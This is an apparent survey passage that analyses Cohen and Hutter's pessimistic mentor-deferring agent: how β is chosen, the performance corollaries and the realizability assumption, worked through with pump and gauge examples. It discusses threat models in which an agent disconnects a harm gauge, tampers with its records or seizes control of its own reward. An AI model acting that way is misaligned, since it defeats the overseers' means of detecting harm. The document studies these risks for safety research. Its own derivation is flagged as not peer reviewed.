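The theorem treats doing nothing as an action like any other. Suppose a fire breaks out in the mine for the first time, and the agent can either wait or turn on sprinklers that nobody has ever used. Either choice would be unprecedented. If the top set contains the zero-reward copies for both events, each choice has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent asks the mentor. If it contains only the copy for waiting, the agent turns on the sprinklers, and if it contains only the copy for the sprinklers, the agent waits. Which copies are in the set depends on their posterior probabilities, not on which outcome would be worse.

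Other designs compare an action with what would happen without it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own, and a guardrail that can withhold its answers. The guardrail estimates the probability $p$ of harm both if the system answers and if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by more than a set threshold. If a fire has a 30% chance of killing someone whether or not the system answers, the log-odds do not change. If the answer raises the chance from 1% to 30%, they rise by about 3.7. Cohen and Hutter's theorem does not include this comparison, so it gives an agent no particular reason to rescue anyone.

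### Step 1,000,000

Some events are unavoidable. Let $E$ contain every history that ends with the millionth action. A program can recognise this event by counting, and it can't have happened before. At step 1,000,000, every available action makes it happen, so the guarantee can hold only if the mentor chooses the action. If β is high enough to keep the failure probability for this event to 1%, an agent that runs that long will defer to the mentor at step 1,000,000 with probability at least 99%, even if the step is harmless.

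Once the mentor acts and a positive reward arrives, the posterior of this event's zero-reward copy falls to 0. There is such a copy for every step number, but their priors shrink towards 0, so the theorem doesn't force the agent to ask for help at every step.

The proof works for this event because it never uses the assumption that $E$ is bad. The first patient cured by a new drug is as unprecedented an event as the first patient killed by it, and if the two zero-reward copies have the same prior, the theorem makes the agent equally unlikely to cause either. The designer doesn't have to define "bad", but exempting good events would require specifying which ones they are. The mentor can still introduce a beneficial novelty, and once it has happened, that event's zero-reward copy no longer gives the agent a reason to avoid it.

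The agent also cannot avoid everything new. Its history never repeats, so every action is unprecedented in some respect, and no β below 1 gives a useful guarantee for all events at once.

### When the record of harm is wrong

A history contains only what gets recorded. Suppose the village gets a gauge that reports floods to the agent, and the designers now think of the catastrophe as "the gauge reports a flood". If the agent disconnects the gauge before running the pump fast, that event never happens, however deep the water gets.

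In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem for a related design, in which a guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that estimate is too high. They consider two theories of the data on harm, one in which the data show harm when it has occurred and another in which they show harm when the recording process has registered it. The theories otherwise make the same predictions, so while the recording works, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, as it does for the true environment and its zero-reward copy.

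For example, suppose the "occurred" theory starts out three times as probable as the "recorded" theory. After a thousand correct records, that ratio is unchanged. Then the village floods while the gauge is disconnected, and the record shows no harm. If the "occurred" theory gave this record a probability of 1% and the "recorded" theory gave it 99%, the "recorded" theory is now 33 times as probable as the "occurred" theory. We can't expect more data to correct this, because all the data come from the recording process, which the "recorded" theory describes correctly.

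In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for systems trained on feedback. In one example, a system learns to tell correct code from faulty code using a human engineer's labels. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, a system that predicts whether the code is correct behaves identically to one that predicts what the engineer would say. Their predictions differ later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. They show that if the training method does not favor one equally capable system over another, it may produce the one that predicts what the engineer would say. If the engineer does make mistakes during training, and the system can learn their pattern, every fully capable system will predict what the engineer would say, including the mistakes.

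Bengio and colleagues' guardrail uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory in a set of plausible ones, without trying to find out which theory is right. If the guardrail is cautious enough, this set probably contains both theories for as long as the recording works. They suggest that if the "occurred" theory counts tampering with the record as a harm, an AI system could avoid the first act of tampering, no matter when the opportunity arises.

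Reward raises the same problem. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that". Such an agent has an incentive to take control of its own reward. In 2020, Cohen and Hutter suggested how pessimism might help. Suppose an agent has one model in which its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, and another in which it depends on the number someone types on a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent with both models in its top set would expect little reward from seizing the keyboard, because doing so would not satisfy the operators. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal and do not claim that it is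 conclusive.

Counting tampering as a harm protects only against the first failure of the record. After that, the "occurred" theory may become so improbable that it drops out of the set. The agent doesn't have to cause the failure, since a gauge that rusts through has the same effect on the probabilities. Someone must also make sure that the theory treats tampering as harmful. The pessimistic agent doesn't need this last step, because "someone disconnects the gauge" is already an event, and the theorem covers it if the history shows it and β is high enough.

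It would be better still if a system could learn about the harm itself and not just reports of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper on the design of trustworthy AI, makes the general point that whether a statement is true matters more than whether someone would say it. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues proposed labeling the training data so that "someone claimed that the village flooded" and "the village flooded" are separate statements. They assume that the system will come to rely on facts about the world because one fact can explain many reports. A single flood would explain a gauge reading, a villager's phone call and an insurance claim, which a theory about reports alone would have to explain one by one. This assumption is plausible when there are many independent reports, but if the gauge is the only source, "the village flooded" and "the gauge reported a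 flood" explain the data equally well.

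## How cautious is cautious enough, and what the caution costs

Cohen and Hutter prove that for every event within the limits on time and memory, and every tolerated failure probability δ, some β is high enough. This does not imply the much stronger claim that a single β is high enough for every event, just as the fact that every whole number has a larger one does not imply that one whole number is larger than all the others.

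Cohen's post about the result on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, puts the steps in the right order and adds that a less simple event needs a higher β. Rohin Shah, who summarised the post in a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, was less clear about the order. He wrote that with a high enough β, "for any event" the agent probably never causes it first, which sounds as if a single β covers all events. He warned that he had not tried to understand the mathematics fully.

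A single β can still cover several events. The theorem guarantees that the failure probability for an event is at most δ if the prior of its zero-reward copy is at least $(1-\beta)/\delta$. The priors of all the copies add up to at most 1, so at most $\delta/(1-\beta)$ different copies can have a prior that large. With β = 0.999 and δ = 0.01, the limit is ten copies.

The proof covers all ten events with a single δ, so the designer does not have to add up ten failure probabilities. The agent can cause one of the events only if the posterior of the true environment falls far enough for that event's copy to drop out of the top set. The least probable copy drops out first, so as long as the posterior stays high enough to keep that copy in the set, the others stay in too.

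### A threshold the designer cannot look up

To keep the failure probability at or below δ, the theorem requires

$$1-\beta\;\le\;\delta\,c_E\,w(\mu).$$

The condition depends on the prior weight of the true environment. The designer chooses the prior and can look up the weight of any given world-model, but doesn't know which model is the true one.

Suppose $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-50}$, $c_E$ is $2^{-20}$ and δ is 0.01. Then $1-\beta$ can be at most $0.01\times 2^{-70}$, or about $8.5\times10^{-24}$, so β has at least 23 nines after the decimal point. Standard 64-bit floating point rounds such a β to 1, where the top set is undefined because no set of models can have a total probability greater than 1.

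A common prior gives a model the weight $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The figures above are generous under this prior, because fifty bits is only about six characters of text. If the true environment needed a one-kilobyte program, $w(\mu)$ would be $2^{-8192}$, and $1-\beta$ would have to be about $10^{-2474}$.

With a prior of this kind, a designer who wanted a safe lower bound on the copy's weight would need to know how long a program for the true environment might be and how much longer it gets when it also has to check for the event. Guessing the total ten bits too low makes the true failure bound about a thousand times the intended one, while guessing ten bits too high makes the agent about a thousand times more cautious than it needs to be.

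Cohen's post suggests that designers can guard against a new kind of disaster if they know only an upper limit on how hard it is to compute. Such a limit is enough to choose a model class that contains the copy, but not to choose β, which depends on the copy's prior. A program can run fast and still be very long, for example if it looks up its answers in a huge table.

Program length also depends on the programming language. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses this for agents that consider every computable environment. Changing the language changes the shortest program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, which is tolerable in pure prediction because the number of errors also changes by at most a constant. The change matters more for the threshold. If a different language adds 30 bits to the program for the copy, the required $1-\beta$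 shrinks by a factor of about a billion.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) face the same difficulty in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, with a related agent that imitates a human demonstrator. The agent's caution parameter α determines which models of the demonstrator it considers, and a smaller α admits more of them. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the demonstrator's true policy. Programmers who need an imitator presumably don't know that policy, so they have to estimate its prior.

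Choosing a prior that gives the zero-reward copies far more weight might avoid the problem, but Leike and Hutter show that such a prior can trap the agent in a poor policy. Their "dogmatic prior" gives more than half of its weight to a world that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives zero reward for ever after the first departure from it. Their example uses an ordinary Bayesian agent, which maximises average value. If this world has a weight of 10/11, any departure has a value of at most 1/11, so the agent follows the fixed policy for as long as it expects a value above 0.1, however poor the policy is, and while it does so it never gets evidence against the threat of zero reward.

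Leike and Hutter treat this as a malfunction, but it works the same way as the zero-reward copy that protects the village in the pump example. The pessimistic agent needs a much smaller weight on the threat, just above $1-\beta$.

### What experience can and cannot change

Cohen and Hutter argue that the factor $w(\mu)$ is less of a problem than it looks. The mentor could choose every action for a long initial period, and the agent would use the resulting posterior as its prior from then on. If that period brought the posterior of the truth close to 1, $1-\beta$ in the example above would only need to be as small as about $9.5\times10^{-9}$, or $0.01\times2^{-20}$.

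Evidence can overcome a prior of $2^{-50}$ because its effects multiply. In the pump example, a slow run that gives 0.8 multiplies the odds of the true environment μ against its rival ρ by 2/3, and a slow run that gives 0.4 multiplies them by 2. One of each raises the odds by a factor of 4/3. If the agent started with odds of $2^{50}$ to 1 in favour of ρ, about 240 slow runs would typically bring them to even.

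The ratio $c_E$ stays the same however many slow runs there are, because the truth and its copy predict the same results until the event happens. It changes only when somebody causes the event, and by then the guarantee no longer holds.

The fixed ratio also limits how far $w(\mu)$ can rise. In the pump example, the truth is always four times as probable as its copy. After thousands of slow runs, ρ and its copy have almost no posterior weight, so the truth has a posterior of about 0.8 and its copy about 0.2. The copy started at 0.15, so the required $1-\beta$ for δ = 0.01 has only relaxed from 0.0015 to 0.002. In a rich model class, the truth shares the posterior with a copy for every event that has not yet happened, and with any other model that differs from it only about things nobody has done. Experience brings the truth's posterior close to 1 only if the combined prior weight of these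 models was small compared with the truth's.

### Below the threshold

The condition on β is sufficient but not necessary. An agent with a lower β may be safe or may cause the event at once, and the theorem does not show which.

The pump example shows how wide the gap can be between the theorem's bound and the agent's behavior. Until the first fast run, μ and ρ together hold 0.80 of the posterior, so if β is 0.8 or more, the top set always includes at least one zero-reward copy and the agent never runs the pump fast on its own. If β is 0.79, the agent floods the village on the first step. The theorem's bound on the probability of failure is 133% at β = 0.8 and 140% at β = 0.79, both uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%. The bound drops below 100% only when β is above 0.85, and getting it down to 1% requires β = 0.9985.

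To rely on this gap, a designer would need the complete list of models and their weights, which only the small example provides. Cohen does expect some kinds of good behaviour well below the threshold. For example, an agent that could seize the keyboard on which someone types its reward needs only one rival model in its top set to hold back. He thinks this takes a much lower β than ensuring a tiny failure probability for the event "everyone is probably about to be dead", though he presents this as an intuition.

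The forum post *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* raises the more general objection that there is no principled way to choose such a parameter. An agent with no pessimism maximises reward and a completely pessimistic one does nothing new, but the behaviour between these extremes is unknown. The best setting may also depend on facts that are still uncertain. If the agent finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons, the right degree of caution depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

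For the theorem's own purpose, a principled choice of β is one large enough to meet the condition for the least probable copy that matters. Raising β further never weakens the guarantee. But the guarantee covers only what the agent causes, so it doesn't help when the agent leaves the cancel button alone. The objection is strongest for a designer who wants both safety and useful work, because every β that allows useful work may be too low to meet the condition.

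### How well the agent eventually performs

Cohen and Hutter prove two long-run results that hold for any β between 0 and 1. They assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, that the mentor's policy is among its mentor-models, and that the agent's rewards stay above a fixed positive number.

Corollary 6 compares the pessimistic policy $\pi^\beta$ with the mentor's policy $\pi^m$:

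$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\Big(V^{\pi^\beta}_{\mu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi^m}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big)\ge 0\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

For any margin, however small, there is a time after which the pessimistic policy is never worse than the mentor's by more than that margin. Both policies are evaluated from the agent's situation at the time of comparison. If the agent had already entered a trap, the comparison would be with what the mentor could earn inside the trap, so the corollary adds nothing to the safety theorem.

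The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent never stops taking a mentor-model and world-model seriously, and that they repeatedly predict a value 0.07 higher than its own policy really has. Each time, there is some chance that the agent hands over to the mentor for many consecutive steps. With infinitely many opportunities, this happens infinitely often, and the agent learns what the mentor's policy achieves over that many steps. If the advantage appeared within those steps, the agent would already be choosing the better actions itself, so the advantage must come later. But with a discount factor of 0.99, everything after 349 steps adds less than 0.03 to the value, which is too little to account for the predicted difference even after allowing for small errors in the agent's predictions.

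This argument gives no useful estimate of how long the learning takes. If the agent had a 1 in 80 chance of asking at each step, as it did at the start of the pump example with β = 0.9, the probability of it asking 349 times in a row would be about $10^{-664}$. Infinitely many opportunities make up for that, but no finite lifetime would. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but they wrote in 2020 that they knew of no finite performance bound for general environments, except for errors in predicting the results of the agent's own policy.

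By Corollary 7, the probability that the agent asks for help at step $t$ goes to 0 as $t$ grows. Shah's summary says the agent asks the mentor only finitely many times, but that does not follow from the corollary. If the probability at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, it would go to 0, yet the agent would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop asking. The paper proves a finite number of requests only for the zero condition, in which every policy has a worst-case value of 0.

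The agent can also do better than its mentor. Theorem 15 shows this for the mentor who tosses a coin between heads, with a reward of 1, and tails, with a reward of 1/2. The mentor's policy always has a value of 3/4, so by Corollary 6 the agent's value must eventually stay at or above 3/4, apart from a margin that shrinks to nothing. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent is about to choose tails. If it then alternated between heads and tails, its value at that moment would be

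$$\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{0.9}{1+0.9}\approx 0.737,$$

because the lower reward comes first and counts for more. This is less than 3/4, so after any tails the agent must soon make up for it with more heads than tails. The proof guarantees a long-run share of heads of at least about 51% for this discount factor. An agent that had learned both rewards could simply choose heads every time, so the 51% reflects the method of proof more than the agent's ability.

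### A hundred steps or three billion years

None of these results limits how long the agent may keep deferring. A simple model class shows the problem. It contains the true environment, with almost all of the prior probability, and the zero-reward copy for some dangerous event, with prior probability $2^{-20}$. For every positive integer $n$, it also contains a model in which reward stops forever at step $n$, whatever the agent does. These models share a further $2^{-20}$ of prior probability, and the model for step $n$ gets a fraction $1/(n(n+1))$ of it.

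At step $n$, the models that predicted an earlier end have already failed, and the remaining ones have about $2^{-20}/n$ between them. As long as this is more than $1-\beta$, the agent has to add some of them to its top set. The most probable is the one in which reward stops right now. Every policy has value 0 in that model, so the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses the action. The agent starts to act for itself only when

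$$n>\frac{2^{-20}}{1-\beta}.$$

A designer who knew that the truth has a prior close to 1 could use the $1-\beta$ of $9.5\times10^{-9}$ from above, and the agent would defer for about 100 steps. A designer who knew only that this prior was at least $2^{-50}$ would have to use a $1-\beta$ of $8.5\times10^{-24}$. The same agent in the same environment would then defer for about $10^{17}$ steps, which is more than three billion years at one step per second.

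Corollaries 6 and 7 hold for both agents. In addition, after three billion years, the second agent stops asking its mentor for help and does at least as well as the mentor.

The wait is so long because each step rules out only one of the doubtful models, so the total doubt shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. When every observation counts against every wrong model, doubt shrinks much faster, and even an extremely cautious agent can need little help. Cohen and colleagues tested their imitation agent on a small example of this kind, in which a travel agent picks restaurants for three clients. Each choice consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the imitator has about half a million models of how she chooses. With α set to $10^{-14}$, it asked her for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs. Only about three steps in eight call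 for a restaurant, so it asked for help with about 4% of the choices. A client leaves if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes, and no client left.

In that example, reducing α by another factor of a thousand should add only about as many questions as the previous thousandfold reduction did. The pessimistic agent's model class is less favorable because it is designed to include possibilities that experience rules out slowly or never.

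### Whether a safe agent would be useful

Cohen wrote in his post that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and would almost certainly be less likely to exceed a human's reward, though he had not tried to prove this. He was unsure how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism "where we could be confident it is safe". With β that high, he wrote, it might never become particularly superhuman.

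Shah agreed that the idea was worth pursuing. He called it an underrated point that AI systems could, in some sense, avoid an existential catastrophe just by not doing drastic things in new situations. But he doubted that a method which knows nothing about human values could be safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and still useful enough to replace other techniques. He had the same doubt about impact measures, which discourage an agent from changing its surroundings too much. He also thought that at a safe β the agent might end up always deferring to its mentor. Corollary 7 rules out deferring forever for every β below 1, but deferring for three billion years would be no different in practice.

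In an appendix to the paper, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent could still outperform some of its mentors. It must do so to be worth building, since an agent that merely imitated a person would also reach the mentor's level. They expect an agent with no pessimism, which acts on its single most probable model, to do much better than a human at most tasks, because humans are far from optimal. Unless performance drops suddenly as pessimism increases, somewhat pessimistic agents should still have a modest advantage. For a 99% pessimistic agent, they ask how often people overlook patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have seen, and hesitantly answer "very often".

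The weakness of this argument is the 99% figure. For the event with a $c_E$ of $2^{-20}$, the theorem's bound on the failure probability at β = 0.99 is about 10,000 when the posterior of the truth is already close to 1. Since a probability can't exceed 1, this bound guarantees nothing. The case for usefulness and the guarantee of safety therefore apply to agents with very different settings. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues later measured how safety trades off against reward in a small simulation of their guardrail, which is a different design.

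Part of the argument still holds at a much higher β. An agent can quickly become almost certain of a pattern that keeps repeating. If each observation is twice as likely under the pattern as under coincidence, 27 observations reduce the odds of coincidence to less than one in a hundred million, and 77 are enough to reduce them below $8.5\times10^{-24}$. A very pessimistic agent could exploit such patterns, as long as it did so by familiar means. For example, it could learn to choose heads, because the mentor has often chosen heads.

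Watching the mentor's old methods does not reduce the doubt about what happens the first time someone tries a new one. A high value of the caution parameter β therefore holds the agent back from harmless new methods as well as harmful ones. How far such an agent could surpass its mentor depends on how much a person could improve by choosing better among things people already do. Cohen's thesis, completed in 2023, is more confident than his post and presents pessimism as a viable path to safe agents.

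## Realizability: assuming that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses

All of Cohen and Hutter's guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true environment μ is in the agent's model class and has positive prior probability. Even a class with an enormous number of world-models satisfies this assumption only if one of them matches the world exactly, including the parts irrelevant to the agent's task. A model that gets everything right except the error rate of one sensor does not satisfy it.

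### Where the proofs need the truth

The safety proof uses the assumption to ensure that the class contains the zero-reward copy. A program for the copy works by running the program for the truth, so a class that lacks the truth will usually lack the copy too. The proof also needs the assumption to limit how far the posterior of the truth can fall. That limit came from the argument about a gambler who plays at fair odds, which are fair because the bookmaker quotes the true probabilities. If the truth μ is not in the class, the bookmaker can only quote the probabilities of some other model ν. The outcomes still follow μ, so the gambler may win steadily, and the posterior of ν can then fall arbitrarily close to zero.

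The performance results depend on a lemma that Cohen and Hutter call "Merging of Top Opinions", by which the predictions of all the models in the top set approach the true probabilities with probability 1. They first show that every model's posterior converges. Under ξ, the agent's own average over its models, each posterior is a martingale that stays between 0 and 1, so it converges with probability 1. The same holds in the true environment μ, because ξ includes μ with positive weight $w(\mu)$ and so gives every event at least $w(\mu)$ times its true probability. Since the probability under ξ that a posterior fails to converge is 0, the true probability is also 0.

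The last step fails if $w(\mu)=0$. Suppose a gauge reads 1 with probability 0.6, and the agent has only two models of it, which give that reading probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. In the long run, 60% of the readings will be 1, but both models, and every average of them, give this outcome probability 0. Without the lemma, Cohen and Hutter cannot show that the agent eventually matches its mentor, that its requests for help become rare, or that the zero condition arises only finitely often.

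The performance results also require the mentor's true policy to be among the mentor-models. Suppose the agent has two of these, "always heads" and "always tails", and the mentor alternates. After one heads and one tails, both models are ruled out, and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. Less extreme errors lead the agent to misjudge what the mentor could earn, so it asks for help too often or too rarely. Such errors can reduce reward but do not weaken the safety bound.

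### A class that contains everything computable

Cohen and Hutter argue that the class can be large enough to make the assumption "innocuous". Their example is the set of all semicomputable world-models, whose probabilities a program can approximate ever more closely from below, though without a known bound on the remaining error. The set is countable, so every member can have a positive prior, and it includes every environment that a computer could simulate. If the laws of physics are computable, the true environment is in it.

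But no computer, however fast, can run an agent with this class. The reason is easier to see with a predictor of sequences of 0s and 1s that gives every computable sequence a positive prior and always guesses the digit it considers more probable. Every wrong guess at least halves the combined probability that its models gave to the sequence so far. If the true sequence has a prior of $2^{-50}$, this probability can never fall below $2^{-50}$, so the predictor makes at most 50 mistakes.

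Suppose a computer could run the predictor. Another program could then run it and always output the opposite of its guess. The resulting sequence is computable, so the predictor should make only finitely many mistakes on it, but it is wrong every time. This is a contradiction, so no computer can run the predictor.

The safety theorem avoids this problem by using a class of models with limits on time and memory, but a predictor of this kind always needs more time than any model in its class is allowed. If the predictor could run within that time limit, the program that contradicts it could too, and the same contradiction would follow.

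The realizability assumption matters because a real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world. A world-model takes the agent's actions as given, so it need not predict them, but the computer also draws power, heats the room and writes logs that its operators read. The world may also contain a second agent of the same design. To predict all this exactly, a world-model might have to repeat the agent's computation, which takes longer than the class of world-models allows. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, make this point about any learner in a world more complex than itself, and conclude that the realizable setting is "usually only a toy model". Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, add that any family of models containing an exact description of physical law would be intractably large.

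### Agents inside the world they model

Game theorists met the same difficulty in the 1990s. If two players both learn by Bayes' rule, each needs a prior that gives some probability to what the other actually does. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called this condition a grain of truth. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who consider that whole class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes slow progress after 1993, with several impossibility results and solutions only for small classes.

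Their own solution gives the players a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose 0 or 1, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. No prediction of definite choices can be right if both players know it, because the predicted loser would switch. But the oracle can consistently answer that both players choose at random with equal probabilities. Each player then does equally well with either choice, so neither has a reason to depart from the prediction.

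With the oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a class that contains all computable strategies and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. An earlier version of the work, from 2016, concentrated on players who act on a model drawn at random from their posterior, and did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new strategies are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce approximations that converge to the right answer, but nobody can tell after any finite number of them how much error remains.

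Wyeth and Hutter's companion study, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examines AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. They compare AIXI to a video game player who presses buttons from outside the game and does not expect it to change how he thinks. A natural repair is to let the agent treat its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. But those actions come from a computation outside the class of hypotheses it considers, so Wyeth and Hutter analyze the worst case. They show that the repaired agent's predictions can then fail even in a world where each observation just repeats the last action.

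The failure requires a sequence of actions that no program could generate, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever produce one. They also show that the agent learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes, if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. They prefer a version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle and is included in its own class of hypotheses, but they call its unlimited computing power a serious limitation.

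Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, replace environments with "universes", which contain the agent as well as everything around it. Their agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, so its actions can be evidence about the world. If it plays a game against an exact copy of itself, its decision to cooperate is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct a class that contains all computable universes and still has a grain of truth.

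These results show that realizability can hold without contradiction for an agent that is part of its world. They do not establish it for a class with a time limit, which is the kind a computer could use. They also concern agents that maximise expected reward, so a pessimistic agent, which ranks its models and keeps only those at the top, would need a separate proof that it belongs to such a class.

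### A gauge and a lever

An agent whose class lacks the truth can fail badly, even if the error concerns something harmless. Suppose the agent sees a reading from a gauge at every step and can pull a lever. As long as it leaves the lever alone, it receives a reward of 0.5 per step. Its class contains only two models, each with a prior of one half:

| | Probability that the gauge reads 1 | After a pull of the lever |
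|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.6 | somebody dies, and reward is 0 for ever |
| Model A | 0.5 | the lever is safe, and reward is 1 for ever |
| Model B | 0.9 | somebody dies, and reward is 0 for ever |

With β = 0.99, the top set initially contains both models. Pulling the lever has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent does not pull it.

Each reading of 1 multiplies the odds of B against A by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each reading of 0 multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. On average, the logarithm of the odds changes per step by

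$$0.6\ln 1.8+0.4\ln 0.2\approx -0.29.$$

After 100 steps with 60 ones, the odds of B have fallen to about $2\times10^{-13}$ of their starting value. B typically drops out of the top set after about 16 steps. Only A remains, and under A the best policy is to pull the lever. The agent's worst-case value is now 1, the highest possible, so it does not ask the mentor before it kills somebody.

A larger β only delays this. Each additional nine in β delays it by about eight steps. The extreme setting from the previous section, with $1-\beta=8.5\times10^{-24}$, would protect the person at the lever for about 183 steps.

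Suppose the gambler bets according to A against a bookmaker who quotes B's probabilities. If B were true, his wealth would on average be multiplied at each step by $0.9\times\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.1\times\frac{0.5}{0.1}=1$, as in any fair game. But the gauge actually reads 1 with probability 0.6, so the average factor is $0.6\times\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.4\times\frac{0.5}{0.1}$, or about 2.33. Ville's inequality does not apply to this game because the gambler's wealth grows on average.

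The gauge gives no evidence about the lever. The agent dropped B because B was further from the truth about the gauge, and in doing so it lost B's correct warning about the lever.

### Safety without the truth

The agent would have been safe if A had also had a zero-reward copy with the same gauge but a lethal lever. This idea generalises and shows how much of the safety guarantee depends on realizability. The derivation below is not Cohen and Hutter's and has not been peer reviewed, so it needs line-by-line checking.

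Fix an event $E$, and count programs in the model class as separate models even if they make the same predictions. Suppose every program $p$ has a zero-reward copy $p_E$ in the class, no two programs share a copy, and each copy has at least $c$ times the prior of its original, for some fixed $c > 0$.

1. Until $E$ happens, Bayes' rule preserves the ratio between the weights of $p$ and $p_E$, as it does for the truth and its copy: $w(p_E\mid h_{<t})\ge c\,w(p\mid h_{<t})$.
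2. Adding this up over all programs in the class gives
$$\sum_p w(p_E\mid h_{<t})\;\ge\; c\sum_p w(p\mid h_{<t})=c.$$
3. No two programs share a copy, so the left-hand sum counts each copy once. The copies together therefore hold at least $c$ of the posterior.
4. A top set without any copy would have a total posterior of at most $1-c$. But the total of the top set is always greater than β. If β is at least $1-c$, the top set must contain a copy.
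5. As in the original proof, an agent with such a copy in its top set either avoids $E$ or leaves the action to the mentor.

The agent is therefore never the first to cause $E$. The argument does not use the true environment, and the conclusion has no failure probability.

The argument does require the posterior to exist. If the truth is outside the class, every model may have given probability 0 to what happens, which leaves the posterior undefined. Since the sets of possible observations and rewards are finite, the designer can prevent this by including a program that gives every outcome positive probability.

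In the third step, it matters that the class counts programs rather than predictions. Two world-models may agree until somebody pulls the lever and differ only afterwards. Their zero-reward copies make identical predictions, so a class that listed each set of predictions once would contain a single copy for both, perhaps with too little weight. If the copies are programs, each can be the original program plus a fixed piece of code that checks for $E$ and then sets the reward to 0. If a program of $\ell$ bits has prior $2^{-\ell}$ and the extra code takes $k$ bits, then $c$ is $2^{-k}$ for every program in the class. As in the original theorem, the limits on time and memory must allow for the check.

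For a 20-bit check, $1-\beta$ can be as large as $2^{-20}$, or about $9.5\times10^{-7}$, whereas the original theorem required it to be about $8.5\times10^{-24}$ for the same event. The derivation also explains why a β of 0.8 was enough for the pump, where the copies always had 0.2 of the posterior before the first fast run. Ebtekar and Cohen's later agent gets its guarantee from a similar sum over all the pessimistic versions.

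In the gauge example, suppose the prior is 0.45 for A, 0.05 for A's copy and 0.50 for B. The gauge readings eventually eliminate B, but A stays nine times as probable as its copy. A therefore never has more than 0.9 of the posterior, so an agent with β = 0.9 always adds a second model, either B or the copy. Both predict that pulling the lever ends all reward, so the agent never pulls it, even though every model it has is wrong about the gauge.

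### What the copies do not provide

The copies do not make the agent perform well. Suppose it can also bet on the gauge, with a reward of 0.8 if the gauge reads 1 and 0.1 if it reads 0. The true average reward for a bet is 0.52, slightly more than the 0.5 for doing nothing. But once the readings have eliminated B, both remaining models predict an average of 0.45, so the agent never bets.

If the mentor bets at every step, he earns 0.02 more per step than the agent, forever. The agent does not learn this by asking him, because his policy is also worth only 0.45 under its models, less than it can get by doing nothing. It watches the gauge at every step, but more data does not help because no model in its class fits. The guarantee that the agent eventually does as well as its mentor therefore fails, although the guarantee about the lever holds.

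A wrong model class can also keep the agent from acting at all. The top set may always contain a model that wrongly predicts all reward will end, and the mentor would then have to choose every action.

Like the original theorem, the derivation covers only events that a program can recognise within the limits. If the lever is lethal only while a certain relay is closed, the program must work out the relay's state from the history to recognise a lethal pull. For other actions, the program may need facts about chemistry, traffic or what people will do next.

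This brings back part of the assumption that the derivation removed. If the world is too complex for any program in the class to describe, the consequences of an action may be too complex as well. The requirement is still weaker than full realizability, because the check for a lethal lever needs the right account of the relay but not of the gauge. But an approximate check defines a slightly different event, and the agent has no guarantee against deaths that the check misses. A detailed check is also long, and if it takes 10,000 bits, $c$ is $2^{-10000}$ and $1-\beta$ has to be about $10^{-3010}$.

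### Near misses and late additions

Statisticians have long worked with models that they know to be wrong. They often ask for a weaker result, in which the learner finds the hypothesis in its class that is nearest to the truth. The usual measure of distance is KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the true probability of an outcome and the model's:

$$D(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\sum_x \mu(x)\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}.$$

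For the gauge, this distance is 0.020 for A and 0.311 for B. The difference, about 0.29, is how much the logarithm of B's odds fell per step. Bayes' rule did find the nearest hypothesis, A, but A makes the false claim about the lever. The distance is measured on familiar data, so it doesn't include errors about actions that nobody has tried.

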